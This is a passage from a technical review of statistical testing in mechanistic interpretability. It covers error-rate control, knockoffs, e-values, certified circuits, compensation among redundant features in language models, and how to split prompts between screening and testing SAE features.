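Nobody appears to have tested a large set of a model's features for mediation while controlling the familywise error rate (FWER). The studies that do limit false findings test narrower claims, such as whether a feature helps to predict a label or whether ablating it changes the output. Moghadasi and Ghaderi controlled the FWER with Holm's procedure, but only in tests of association. Most of the other studies control the false discovery rate instead.

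### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested which SAE features help to predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The model was Pythia-70M, and the SAE had 32,768 features. Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activity on 4,096 sentences and tested them with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. The method has four steps:

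1. For each feature, generate a knockoff that has the same correlations with the other features, without using the labels.
2. Fit one regression that predicts the label from all the features and all the knockoffs.
3. Give each feature the score W, the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's.
4. Find the smallest t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most q, and select the features with W ≥ t.

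If a feature adds nothing to the prediction once the other features are known, it is interchangeable with its knockoff in the regression, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many of these null features have W at or above t. Knockoff+ uses this estimate to choose t and keeps the FDR at or below q however the features depend on one another.

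With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and Enkhbayar selected 129 features. At most 11 features could have scored −0.158 or lower, because a twelfth would have pushed the ratio above 0.1.

The guarantee requires knowing the joint distribution of the features, which Enkhbayar approximates with a normal distribution. SAE features are far from normal, since most are exactly zero on most text. One of the ten highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of the sentences, while a normally distributed knockoff is almost never zero, so the two are easy to tell apart even if the feature is irrelevant to sentiment. The true FDR could therefore be above or below 10%.

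Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the rest do not. The second claim doesn't follow, because the method can miss both features in a pair of near-copies, where each adds little once the other is known. Enkhbayar also suggests that the features with the most negative scores are misleading, but null features produce negative scores by chance, and the method relies on this to estimate its errors.

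The screen ignored the labels, so it didn't favour features that matched them by chance. But it changed the hypothesis, which now concerns what a feature adds to the other 511 that the screen kept. A feature can pass because it correlates with a better predictor among the 32,256 that the screen dropped.

The labels also came from human readers rather than the model's output, so the test concerns what the features reveal about the text, not their effect on the model. The two can differ widely, as an example from Guo and colleagues shows. They selected features using a feature-importance test with an FDR correction, then ablated some of them on the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Before any ablation, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed this, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd of 39 raised it to 40.3%. They picked this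 example after seeing their main results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Betting on ablations

Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a poster at an ICML workshop in 2026, tested individual SAE features by ablation, using e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a non-negative random variable whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, the e-value then reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so rejecting the null when it is at least 1/α gives a valid test at level α (*Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, 2026).

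*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes how to build an e-value by betting against the null. In a simple version for ablation, the null hypothesis is that ablating a feature is as likely to raise the logit difference as to lower it. The researcher starts with a wealth of 1 and, on each prompt, stakes half of it on a fall. Wealth is multiplied by 1.5 after a fall and by 0.5 after a rise. If the null is true, the two multipliers average to 1, so the expected wealth stays at 1. After 16 falls in 20 prompts, the wealth is 1.5¹⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 41. This is above 20 (1/0.05), so the researcher can reject the null at the 5% level.

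The researcher can check the wealth after every prompt and stop at any point, because no stopping rule makes a fair bet profitable on average. Checking an ordinary p-value after every prompt, and stopping as soon as it fell below 0.05, would inflate the error rate. This flexibility of betting reduces the test's power somewhat. An e-value of 41 is only as strong as a p-value of 0.024, whereas a standard test of the same 16 falls in 20 prompts gives a p-value of 0.006.

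To test many features, Khera used the e-BH rule, which Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas published in 2022. With K candidates, it finds the largest k for which at least k features have an e-value of K/(αk) or more, and rejects the null for the k features with the largest e-values. The proof that this controls the FDR is short. Suppose the rule rejects R hypotheses. Every rejected feature has an e-value E_i of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE_i/K. The share of false rejections is the sum of 1/R over the null features that the rule rejects, and so

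share of false rejections ≤ (α/K) × (sum of E_i over all null features).

Each of these e-values has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the expected share is at most α. The proof uses only expectations, so overlapping features don't affect it.

On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, Khera tested 89 candidate features at a target false discovery rate of 5%, and six passed. Each of the six must have had an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. Five of them have published interpretations that match the task. On an artificial task where the true causes were known, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs.

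The guarantee depends on how Khera chose the 89 candidates, which is not stated in the abstract. It holds if the choice was based on other prompts or on the features' published descriptions. If the choice was based on ablation effects on the same prompts, the guarantee holds only if K counts every feature that Khera could have chosen. For one of GPT-2 small's public SAEs, K would then be 24,576, and each of the six would need an e-value of 81,920.

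Khera also ran knockoffs on the same data and selected no features. The knockoff+ rule may have guaranteed this result. Even when no feature has a large negative score, the ratio in step 4 is 1 divided by the number selected, so at a 5% target the rule must select at least 20 features or none. If Khera used this rule at the same 5% target, it could not have selected just six features, however strong the evidence. The rule was better suited to Enkhbayar's problem, which had a 10% target and over a hundred features to find.

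Because Khera used ablation, the six results concern only the second link in a mediation claim.

### A screen that uses no prompts

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested features that respond to one word and its variants. They chose the features for their ablations from the weights alone. They compared each feature's direction with the vector the language model uses to represent each token (a word or part of a word), and kept the features that matched one token much better than any other, using a cut-off at the top 1% of each layer. This screen uses no prompts, so a chance ablation result can't affect which features are selected.

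They then ablated the features and measured the logit of the matching token. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the logit fell significantly in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. Each hypothesis was about a whole layer, so the false discovery rate guarantee applies to the list of layers, not to individual features. Many of the effects were also small. Ablation changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of the features for numbers, but for only 13% of those for content nouns.

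Part of the result may follow from how the features were chosen. GPT-2 and the Gemma models use the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score the next token. Removing a direction close to a token's vector therefore tends to lower that token's logit automatically, especially in late layers, where little computation remains, so the null hypothesis of no effect was unlikely from the start. More surprisingly, on the same base model, features from some SAE families mattered much more than features from another, so a causal claim about a feature may hold for only one SAE.

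### Certifying that a circuit is stable

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do control the FWER, but for a different kind of claim. Because circuit searches are so sensitive to the choice of prompts, their method keeps only the connections that a search finds consistently. In GPT-2 small, they applied it to EAP-IG, which scored 32,491 connections between the model's components, using 100 prompts for each task:

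1. Delete each prompt with a fixed probability, run the search on the rest, and repeat this several times. For each connection, record whether the search usually includes it or leaves it out.
2. Run the search another 1,000 times with fresh random deletions, and count how often it makes the same decision.
3. Test the null hypothesis that the true frequency of this decision is at most τ, a threshold between 0.85 and 0.95.
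4. Certify the decision if the p-value is at most 0.001/32,491, or about 3.1 × 10⁻⁸. The final circuit contains only the connections certified as included.

Because step 2 uses fresh runs, the choice of hypothesis is independent of its test. With τ = 0.9, the search must make the same decision in about 948 of the 1,000 runs. The Bonferroni correction allows for any dependence between connections, and the runs are independent because a computer draws the deletions. The FWER guarantee therefore needs no assumptions about the model or the prompts.

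A certified decision also holds if someone edits up to r of the prompts. To see why, let p be the probability of deleting a prompt. In a random run, all r edited prompts disappear with probability p^r, and the search then receives the same data as before. The edits can therefore change the frequency of a decision by at most 1 − p^r. A frequency above τ stays above one half as long as

p^r ≥ 1.5 − τ.

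For IOI, τ was 0.9 and p was 0.95, which gives r = 9. After nine edits, the search is guaranteed to make the same decision in most runs, but not in at least 90% of them, so a new certification could leave the connection out.

For the other two tasks, Anani and colleagues report guarantees against 42 and 50 edits, with a deletion probability of 0.99. These guarantees are harder to explain because, with 100 prompts, about 37% of the runs would have no prompts left. A connection could then appear in at most 63% of runs, well below τ, unless the search also returned it when given no data. A detail missing from the description may explain this.

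They compared the certified circuits with ordinary EAP-IG circuits, each at the size that gave the highest accuracy. Here are the share of connections kept and the accuracy of the circuit alone, on prompts like the original ones and on prompts with added distractions:

| Task | Prompts | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Similar | 30.0%, accuracy 100% | 12.9%, accuracy 100% |
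| IOI | Distracting | 80.0%, accuracy 99% | 48.7%, accuracy 100% |
| Harder IOI | Similar | 20.0%, accuracy 100% | 12.5%, accuracy 100% |
| Harder IOI | Distracting | 30.0%, accuracy 85% | 29.7%, accuracy 91% |
| Year ranges | Similar | 4.0%, accuracy 100% | 1.0%, accuracy 100% |
| Year ranges | Distracting | 4.0%, accuracy 100% | 0.8%, accuracy 100% |

The certified circuits are usually much smaller for the same accuracy, although the IOI circuit still has about 4,200 connections. The accuracy gains are less certain because each test used 100 prompts, so the largest gain amounts to six prompts. Anani and colleagues also chose τ and the deletion probability based on accuracy on those same prompts.

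The reported gains are larger for image classifiers. On one set of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 network was right 7% of the time, ordinary circuits 60% and certified circuits 94%. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would have scored 100%, so these figures don't show that the circuits can tell classes apart.

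The FWER here is the probability of certifying at least one decision that the search does not make consistently. Controlling it does not show that a certified connection mediates the behaviour. If a search makes the same mistake on most sets of prompts, as attribution patching often does, the method will certify that mistake.

Formal verification can give guarantees with no error rate, because it doesn't rely on random samples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use neural network verification software to prove that a circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the full model's output for every input in a continuous region. But the proofs cover only small changes to particular inputs, and Anani and colleagues note that the approach has so far worked only on small image models.

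### Intervals that allow continuous monitoring

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses betting to estimate the size of an effect, not only to test whether one exists. It produces a confidence sequence, an interval that the researcher updates after every prompt. With 95% probability, the interval contains the true average effect at every point in the experiment, so the researcher can stop at any time. The researcher places a separate series of bets against each possible value of the average, and the interval consists of the values against which the bets have not yet raised the wealth from 1 to 20.

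Asiaee applied this to sets of attention heads that form part of the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Each experiment copied the heads' values from the original prompt into an altered one and measured how much of the original logit difference this restored, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researcher certifies an effect when the lower end of the interval passes a stated value, which makes this a minimum-effect test. The table gives the number of prompts this took:

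| Heads | Average recovery | Prompts to certify at least 0.90 | Prompts to certify at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The number of prompts needed rises steeply as the stated value approaches the true one. Betting greatly reduces that number. A simpler confidence sequence, which uses only the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1, needed 1,875 prompts to certify a recovery of 0.90 for all 13 heads and could not certify 0.95 within 2,000. After 2,000 prompts, its interval extended 0.070 either side of the estimate, compared with 0.005 for betting, which takes advantage of how little the recovery varied between prompts.

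Each of these intervals has its own 5% error rate. For a researcher who compares K components and reports the best, Asiaee suggests dividing the 5% by K, dropping clearly weak candidates early, or using e-values to control the FDR. Dividing by K requires relatively few extra prompts. In the test of 13 heads against 0.90, wealth grows by about 3.6% per prompt. Correcting for 24,576 candidates requires 24,576 times as much wealth, which by a rough calculation takes about 290 more prompts. A single SAE feature would need more, because its effect would rarely be as large and consistent.

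Asiaee's scale can also overstate the effects of weak features, because it counts any recovery below 0 as 0. Suppose patching a feature raises recovery by 0.2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half. Its average effect is zero, but its average score is 0.1, and with enough prompts the method would certify an effect of at least 0.05. A researcher testing single features should use a scale that includes negative values.

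The method also allows adaptive sampling, in which a researcher samples some interventions more often than others, such as those with high attribution scores, and the results are weighted to correct for this. In a test on a network that recognises handwritten digits, adaptive sampling was better for finding failures than for certifying good results. For one simplified version of the network, showing at least 90% agreement with the original took 64 trials with ordinary sampling and 131 with adaptive sampling.

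The same experiments show that a certificate depends heavily on the choice of intervention. Another simplified network agreed with the original 98% of the time when each retained neuron's value had a 10% chance of being replaced by its value on another image, but only 56% of the time when the chance was 50%.

### Choosing between the FWER and the FDR

Khera, Enkhbayar, and Cho and colleagues all control the FDR, and Asiaee proposes moving from Bonferroni to FDR control because Bonferroni loses the most power when a researcher scans many components. For example, if 100 of 24,576 features have overwhelming effects and the rest have none, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold at a 5% target is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, roughly 105 times the Bonferroni threshold. An additional feature with a weaker effect would be much easier to detect at that threshold.

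In this example, the procedure also adds about five false features to the 100 real ones. The guarantee is only an average over the list, and the false features tend to have the weakest evidence. If the researcher singles out the feature that looks most surprising, the probability that it is false could be far above 5%. A claim about a single feature therefore needs familywise control or a new test.

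With e-values, the stricter guarantee may not cost much. Suppose ablating a feature lowers the logit difference on 80% of prompts, and the researcher stakes half their wealth each time, as in the earlier example. The typical number of prompts needed for each guarantee is:

| Guarantee at 5% | E-value needed | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 20 | 16 |
| FDR, 89 candidates, six findings | 297 | 31 |
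| FWER, 89 candidates | 1,780 | 40 |
| FDR, 24,576 candidates, six findings | 81,920 | 61 |
| FWER, 24,576 candidates | 491,520 | 71 |

Wealth grows exponentially when an effect is real, so multiplying the required e-value adds to the number of prompts rather than multiplying it. Controlling the FWER instead of the FDR takes about 32% more prompts with 89 candidates and 16% more with 24,576. Weaker effects require more prompts under both procedures, but these percentages stay about the same. The FDR procedure's advantage is greater if it finds many more than six features.

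Screening also makes FDR control harder to prove, because discarding features can increase the FDR. In the example with 100 real and five false features, a screen that happened to discard the 100 real ones would leave only the false ones. Discarding features can't increase the FWER, because if a list contains no false findings, neither does any part of it.

A researcher who tests the shortlisted features on new prompts can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to them alone, provided that its assumptions about dependence hold. If the researcher screens and tests on the same prompts, entering a p-value of 1 for every untested feature is safe with Holm's procedure but may not be with Benjamini–Hochberg, because the screen can make the p-values depend on one another in ways that the Benjamini–Hochberg proof doesn't allow. A modified version of Benjamini–Hochberg is valid under any dependence,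 but its thresholds for 24,576 features are about 10.7 times stricter.

E-values avoid this problem. The researcher can assign an e-value of 0 to every untested feature and apply e-BH with K equal to the size of the whole family. Replacing an e-value with 0 can't raise its expected value, and e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence among the e-values, so the FDR stays at or below the target whatever screen the researcher used. None of these studies uses this method.

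### Counting the true discoveries

In 2011, Jelle Goeman and Aldo Solari proposed a method that lets researchers choose any set of features, even after looking at the p-values, rather than accept the list that a fixed error rate produces. Researchers then calculate a lower limit on how many features in the set have real effects. With 95% confidence, the limits are correct for every possible set at once.

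A simple version uses Simes' inequality. If the p-values are independent, or positively dependent in certain ways, then with probability at least 1 − α, for every k at once, at most k − 1 true nulls have a p-value of kα/m or less. If a chosen set contains N features with p-values that small, at least N − (k − 1) of them must then be real. The researcher can calculate this lower bound for every k and use the highest.

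Suppose a researcher tests 24,576 features and gets these results:

| k | Threshold | Features that pass | Real features, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 70 | 61 |
| 100 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 120 | 21 |

Using Bonferroni, a researcher would report the 40 features in the first row. Using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, they would report at least 120, with an expected false share of at most 5%. Goeman and Solari's approach lets them report the 70 in the second row and state with 95% confidence that at least 61 are real. If they then study only the 25 of those 70 that respond to names, they can state with the same confidence that at least 16 are real.

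This works after any screen, because the limits hold for every set the screen could have produced. The researcher needs p-values only for the features in the chosen set, but m must still be the size of the whole family.

Dependence between features is again the weak point, because the Simes inequality can fail under some kinds of dependence. If the researcher uses Bonferroni's inequality instead, the limit falls to the number of features in the set that Holm's procedure would reject. For patching effects measured on independent prompts, the researcher can instead set the thresholds by flipping the signs of the effects, as in the maximum-statistic method.

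## What does testing one feature at a time miss when features back each other up?

Nearly all the tests so far change only one feature at a time. If another feature can do the same job, such a test may find no effect even though the model relies on the pair.

### Two features, six interventions

Suppose features A and B are active on the original prompts and inactive on the altered ones. The logit difference is 2 on the original prompts and 0 on the altered ones. In one model either feature is enough to produce the 2, and in another the model needs both. A researcher can remove features from the original run or restore them in the altered run:

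| Change in logit difference | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 0 | −2 |
| Remove B | 0 | −2 |
| Remove both | −2 | −2 |
| Restore A | +2 | 0 |
| Restore B | +2 | 0 |
| Restore both | +2 | +2 |

When either of two features is enough to produce a behaviour, removing them one at a time misses both, because the behaviour persists until both are gone. When the behaviour needs both features, removing either one eliminates it, so each appears to account for the whole effect and the two measured effects add up to twice the effect of removing both.

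Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these two cases OR gates and AND gates, and point out that gradient methods starting from the original prompt miss OR gates completely. For example, the first model's logit difference can be written as 2(a + b − ab), where a and b are 1 when features A and B are active and 0 otherwise. The slope with respect to a is 2(1 − b), which is zero while B is active, so attribution patching gives A a score of zero. By symmetry, B also scores zero.

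A search that removes connections one after another does a little better. Once it discards A, B becomes essential, so it keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. This dependence on order helps explain why such searches give different circuits on different runs. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found that the connections into an OR gate came almost entirely from components with the same function, while those into an AND gate usually came from components with different functions.

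### Compensation in real models

Backup in language models is usually partial. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 prompts that asked for a fact. For each attention layer, it measured how much the layer's output directly raised the logit of the predicted word, and how far that logit fell when the output was replaced with one from another prompt. The fall was often smaller than the direct contribution. In the middle layers, later parts of the network compensated for about 70% of the loss. Another attention layer contributed more, and MLP layers that normally lower the predicted word's logit lowered it less.

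The original IOI study suggested that models learn backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But this Chinchilla model was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Part of the repair came from normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations according to their overall size. Removing a head tends to reduce that size, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this offsets 30% of a head's direct effect.

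They also explain how a model can repair itself without a backup component. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair works this way. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They then varied the strength of those neurons' signal, λ, from its normal value (1) through neutral (0) to its value on the opposite statement (−1). The contribution of a later component closely followed a straight line:

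contribution = own + γλ.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The components with negative slopes oppose the signal while it is present and stop as it fades. If a component's own term happens to cancel γ, the component contributes nothing in the intact model, so a test there will miss it. Zero, mean and resample ablation each set λ to a different value on each prompt, so the amount of compensation also depends on the method. The linear relationship held for seven of the ten IOI heads that could be tested in GPT-2 small, but most of the evidence comes from one true-or-false task.

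The IOI circuit also has the best-known backups. Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed all three, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their increased contribution was supporting the behaviour.

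However, not all eight heads act as backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Without the name movers, one other head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

### Lost power at both stages

Familywise error control still holds when features back each other up. If removing feature A alone changes nothing, the null hypothesis that removing A has no effect is true, so failing to reject it is not an error. The researcher goes wrong only by concluding that A plays no part in the behaviour.

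Partial compensation leaves a smaller effect to detect. If it cancels 70% of a feature's effect, and the variation between prompts stays the same, the researcher needs about 11 times as many prompts for the same power. In a two-stage procedure, the loss occurs twice. Suppose a feature's effect would be six standard errors from zero without compensation. The researcher ablates all 24,576 features of an SAE on one set of prompts, keeps the top 100, and tests those on a second set of the same size. If almost all the other features are null, a normal approximation gives:

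| | No compensation | 70% compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the shortlist | 99.9% | 14% |
| Passes the test, if shortlisted | 99% | 5% |
| Both | 99% | 0.7% |

A gradient screen can discard backups before they are tested. Gong and colleagues scored GPT-2 small's heads in several ways and calculated how often a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen head that was neither a name mover nor a backup in the circuit. The rate was 65% for attribution patching, 67% for AtP* and 60% for single ablation, compared with 50% for guessing. They prove that no score of this kind can always distinguish backups from irrelevant components, because a completely dormant backup can have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component.

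Gong and colleagues' own method removes the name movers first and ranks each remaining head by how much its ablation effect grows, which raised the figure to 94%. Taking the difference between AtP* calculated with and without the name movers did equally well. But the researcher must already know which heads to remove. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. The method therefore suits a second round of testing, after the first has found some strong features. The researcher could then use new prompts to test whether each candidate's effect changes when those features are removed, correcting for the number of candidates.

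Gradients can also err in the other direction. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers to sort numbers and ranked their 20 components by the size of the gradient with respect to each component's weights. Some components ranked far higher than their individual ablation effects justified. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but removing all of them from a model lowered it by 43.8. If the effects added up, a drop that large would take 14 such components. Ye's gradients measure sensitivity to changes in the weights, so the result is weaker evidence about attribution patching, which measures sensitivity to changes in activity.

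### Testing groups of features

Removing A and B together reveals the effect that removing each one separately misses. The 2019 paper by Djordjilović and colleagues that introduced ScreenMin also introduced a global test for mediation by a group, which they applied to all the DNA sites in a gene at once. The test uses the larger of two p-values, one for whether the exposure is associated with any site in the group and one for whether any site is associated with the outcome. A significant result doesn't identify the site responsible, or even show that a single site has both links, since smoking could change one site while a different one affects the risk of cancer.

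Patching a whole group of features from the matching altered prompt avoids that second problem, because it measures the path from input to output directly, but choosing the groups is difficult. An SAE with 24,576 features has about 302 million pairs. Correcting for tests of every pair would take only about 67% more prompts than correcting for tests of single features, but patching every pair on 300 prompts would take 90 billion model runs. Larger groups are far more numerous. Mueller and colleagues note that n neurons can form 2ⁿ different sets.

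A researcher can instead arrange the features in a tree, with the whole SAE at the top, groups of similar features below it and single features at the bottom. Nicolai Meinshausen published a familywise procedure for such trees in 2008, designed for variables in a regression. It tests the top group first and moves down only into groups that pass. A group of size g must have a p-value of at most α × g/m, where m is the number of features:

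| Group size | Threshold at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 24,576 | 0.05 |
| 96 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The procedure can reject a true null only after rejecting every group above it in the tree, including the largest one that is a true null. These largest null groups don't overlap, so their sizes add up to at most m and their thresholds to at most α. By Boole's inequality, the FWER is at most α however the features depend on one another. The proof doesn't assume any relation between a group's effect and its members' effects, so it also holds for patching, where the two can differ widely.

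The tree can save a lot of computation. If five of 256 groups pass, and the researcher then patches each feature in those groups (480 features in total), 300 prompts require about 221,000 model runs, which is 3% of the number needed to patch every feature. Unlike with most shortlists, the researcher can reuse the same prompts at every level, provided that the tree was fixed beforehand or built from other data.

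A group of features can pass the test when none of its members passes alone. Redundancy can produce this pattern, but so can low power, because single features face a stricter threshold. To argue for redundancy, the researcher would also need to show with an equivalence test that the individual effects are small.

The tree fails if it puts A and B in different groups, because removing either group leaves the other feature to produce the behaviour. Grouping features that are active on the same prompts may help. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, ranking heads by whether they were active together identified the backups almost as well as their own method. Testing a group can also fail because its members' effects cancel out. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by 3.68, but it fell by 4.75 when they patched only the 26 heads of the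 IOI circuit. Patching the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already patched.

### Restoring a feature

Patching a feature's original value into the altered run finds either member of an OR gate, because the backup isn't active there. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the value of one name mover head in GPT-2 small in the original run lowered the logit difference by 0.29, which ranked it twelfth among the heads, but restoring its value in the altered run raised the logit difference by 2.58, the largest effect of any head.

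But restoring misses AND gates. Nine heads in the circuit help the model detect which name appears twice. All nine ranked in the top 26 when the researchers removed their values, but only one did when they restored them. The altered prompts had three different names, so the later heads that use this information received little other input they could use.

Restoring a feature also shows only that its value is sufficient, not that the model needs it on the original prompt. Chen and colleagues recommend running both kinds of test, which doubles the computation. If a significant result from either test counts as a finding, the Bonferroni threshold for an SAE with 24,576 features falls to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶.

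Removing and restoring features one at a time can miss some of them, even when both tests are used. Suppose a behaviour needs either both A and B or both C and D. Removing A from the original run changes nothing, because C and D are still there. Restoring A in the altered run also changes nothing, because B is missing. The same is true of B, C and D, so neither test finds any of the four features.

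### Features in successive layers

Suppose the input changes feature A, A changes feature B in a later layer, and B changes the output, with no other route from input to output. Patching either feature alone lowers the logit difference by 2. Both features are mediators, but they lie on the same path, so adding their effects would give 4 when the total is 2. An early feature's effect includes everything it does through later ones, so a list of ten significant features may represent anywhere from one to ten separate paths.

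This chain has the same single and joint effects as an AND gate whose inputs lie side by side. To tell the two apart, the researcher can patch A while holding B at its original value. The effect then disappears in the chain but remains 2 in the AND gate. If part of the effect remains in a real model, A also acts through routes that avoid B. Testing one pair of features this way takes a single extra run per prompt, but a list of 100 features has up to 4,950 pairs.

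The IOI circuit contains many of these sequences. The heads that detect the repeated name pass the information to "S-inhibition" heads, which steer the name movers away from that name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of a detecting head and an S-inhibition head. In every pair, patching one head reduced the effect of patching the other by 0.004 to 0.503.

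## How should prompts and computation be divided between screening and testing?

Patching only a shortlist of features takes far less computation than patching them all. The resulting loss of power depends on whether prompts or computation run out first. The power figures in this section come from a normal approximation, not from a published study.

### When prompts are plentiful

Take one SAE with 24,576 features, a one-sided test for each, and a familywise error rate of 5%. Suppose that patching a mediator changes the logit difference by 0.2 standard deviations on average, where the standard deviation measures how much the effect varies from prompt to prompt. The number of independent prompts needed for each feature is

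n = ((z_t + z_p) / 0.2)².

Here z_t is the number of standard errors a feature must reach to pass the test, and z_p is 0.84 for 80% power. The Bonferroni threshold for the whole SAE puts z_t at 4.61, so n is 743. Patching every feature on 743 prompts takes 18.3 million runs.

If the researcher patches only 100 features on those prompts and keeps the same threshold, the number of runs falls by a factor of 246, to 74,300. If the researcher instead tests the 100 features on fresh prompts and corrects only for those 100, z_t falls to 3.29 and n to 427. That takes 42,700 runs, a further reduction by a factor of only 1.7. Nearly all of the saving comes from testing fewer features rather than from the lighter correction.

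This is because the number of prompts per feature grows very slowly with the size of the family, while the number of runs grows at least in proportion to it. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts over 1.5 million connections between the components of Llama-3.1-8B. By the same formula, testing all of them would take 974 prompts per connection, only 31% more than per feature in the SAE, but about 1.5 billion runs in total, 80 times as many as for the SAE.

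### Recall times power

The 80% in this example is the power for a mediator that reaches the shortlist. The screen's recall is the share of mediators that do. When the screen and the test use separate prompts,

overall power = recall × power of the test.

To reach 80% overall, the test has to make up for whatever the screen loses:

| Recall of the screen | Power needed in the test | Test prompts per feature |
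|---|---|---|
| 99% | 81% | 433 |
| 95% | 84% | 461 |
| 90% | 89% | 509 |
| 85% | 94% | 590 |
| 81% | 99% | 767 |
| Below 80% | Over 100% | Impossible |

At 81% recall, testing each feature takes more than the 743 prompts needed without screening, so the lighter correction no longer saves prompts. The researcher still saves computation because only 100 features have to be patched.

Recall also depends on how many prompts the screen uses. Suppose the screen ranks features as well as patching would on the same prompts. If nearly all features are null, a feature's estimated effect must be about 2.65 standard errors above zero to make the top 100, and a mediator has a 95% chance of reaching that threshold with 461 prompts. The test needs another 461 prompts, as the table shows, so the whole design uses 922 prompts and 46,100 patched runs.

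Alternatively, one can screen and test on the same 743 prompts and keep the whole-family correction, which also gives about 80% power. This takes fewer prompts than using separate sets for screening and testing, but somewhat more computation (74,300 patched runs).

### When there are only 500 prompts

Sometimes a researcher can't get more prompts, for example because people wrote them by hand or because they record real incidents. With 500 prompts and the same effect size, the designs compare as follows:

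| Design | Chance of finding a mediator | Patched runs |
|---|---|---|
| Patch all 24,576 features on 500 prompts | 45% | 12.3 million |
| Screen on 250, patch the top 100 on the other 250 | 31% | 25,000 |
| Screen on 500, patch the top 100 on the same 500, correct for all 24,576 | 43–45% | 50,000 |

In the second design, recall is 70% and the test's power is 45%, and their product is 31%. Dividing the prompts differently helps little. With a shortlist of 100, the best division uses about 210 prompts for the screen and 290 for the test, which gives 33%.

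The third design uses 0.4% as many patched runs as testing everything and keeps nearly all the power, because a feature that can pass a test at 4.61 standard errors is very likely to be among the top 100 on the same prompts. The power would be 43% if the errors in the screen and the test were independent, and it approaches 45% as the screen and the test agree more closely.

Correcting for only 100 features on the same 500 prompts would appear to raise the power to 88%, but this correction is invalid and could add as many as about 12 false findings.

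A researcher who can generate prompts automatically may still have too few independent ones. In the earlier example with eight objects, any number of prompts was equivalent to at most 80 independent ones. With 80 independent prompts, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations at the whole-family threshold would be about 0.2%.

### Why biomedical studies make a different trade

Biomedical researchers, by contrast, can usually test another candidate mediator more easily than they can add another participant. The study of fish intake and colorectal adenoma had 258 participants and 149 metabolites. Once the laboratory had analysed the blood, testing one more metabolite only required fitting two more regressions, whereas adding a participant meant recruiting and examining another person.

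Testing fewer metabolites would therefore have saved almost nothing, and the main benefit of a shortlist was the lighter correction. That benefit can be large when subjects are scarce. In the example above, the lighter correction reduces the number needed from 743 to 427, a difference that would matter a great deal in a clinical study. ScreenMin suits this situation because it lightens the correction and still uses every subject in both steps.

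For an interpretability researcher with a prompt generator, 316 extra prompts are cheap, but testing every feature, as ScreenMin requires, is not.

### What patching costs on current models

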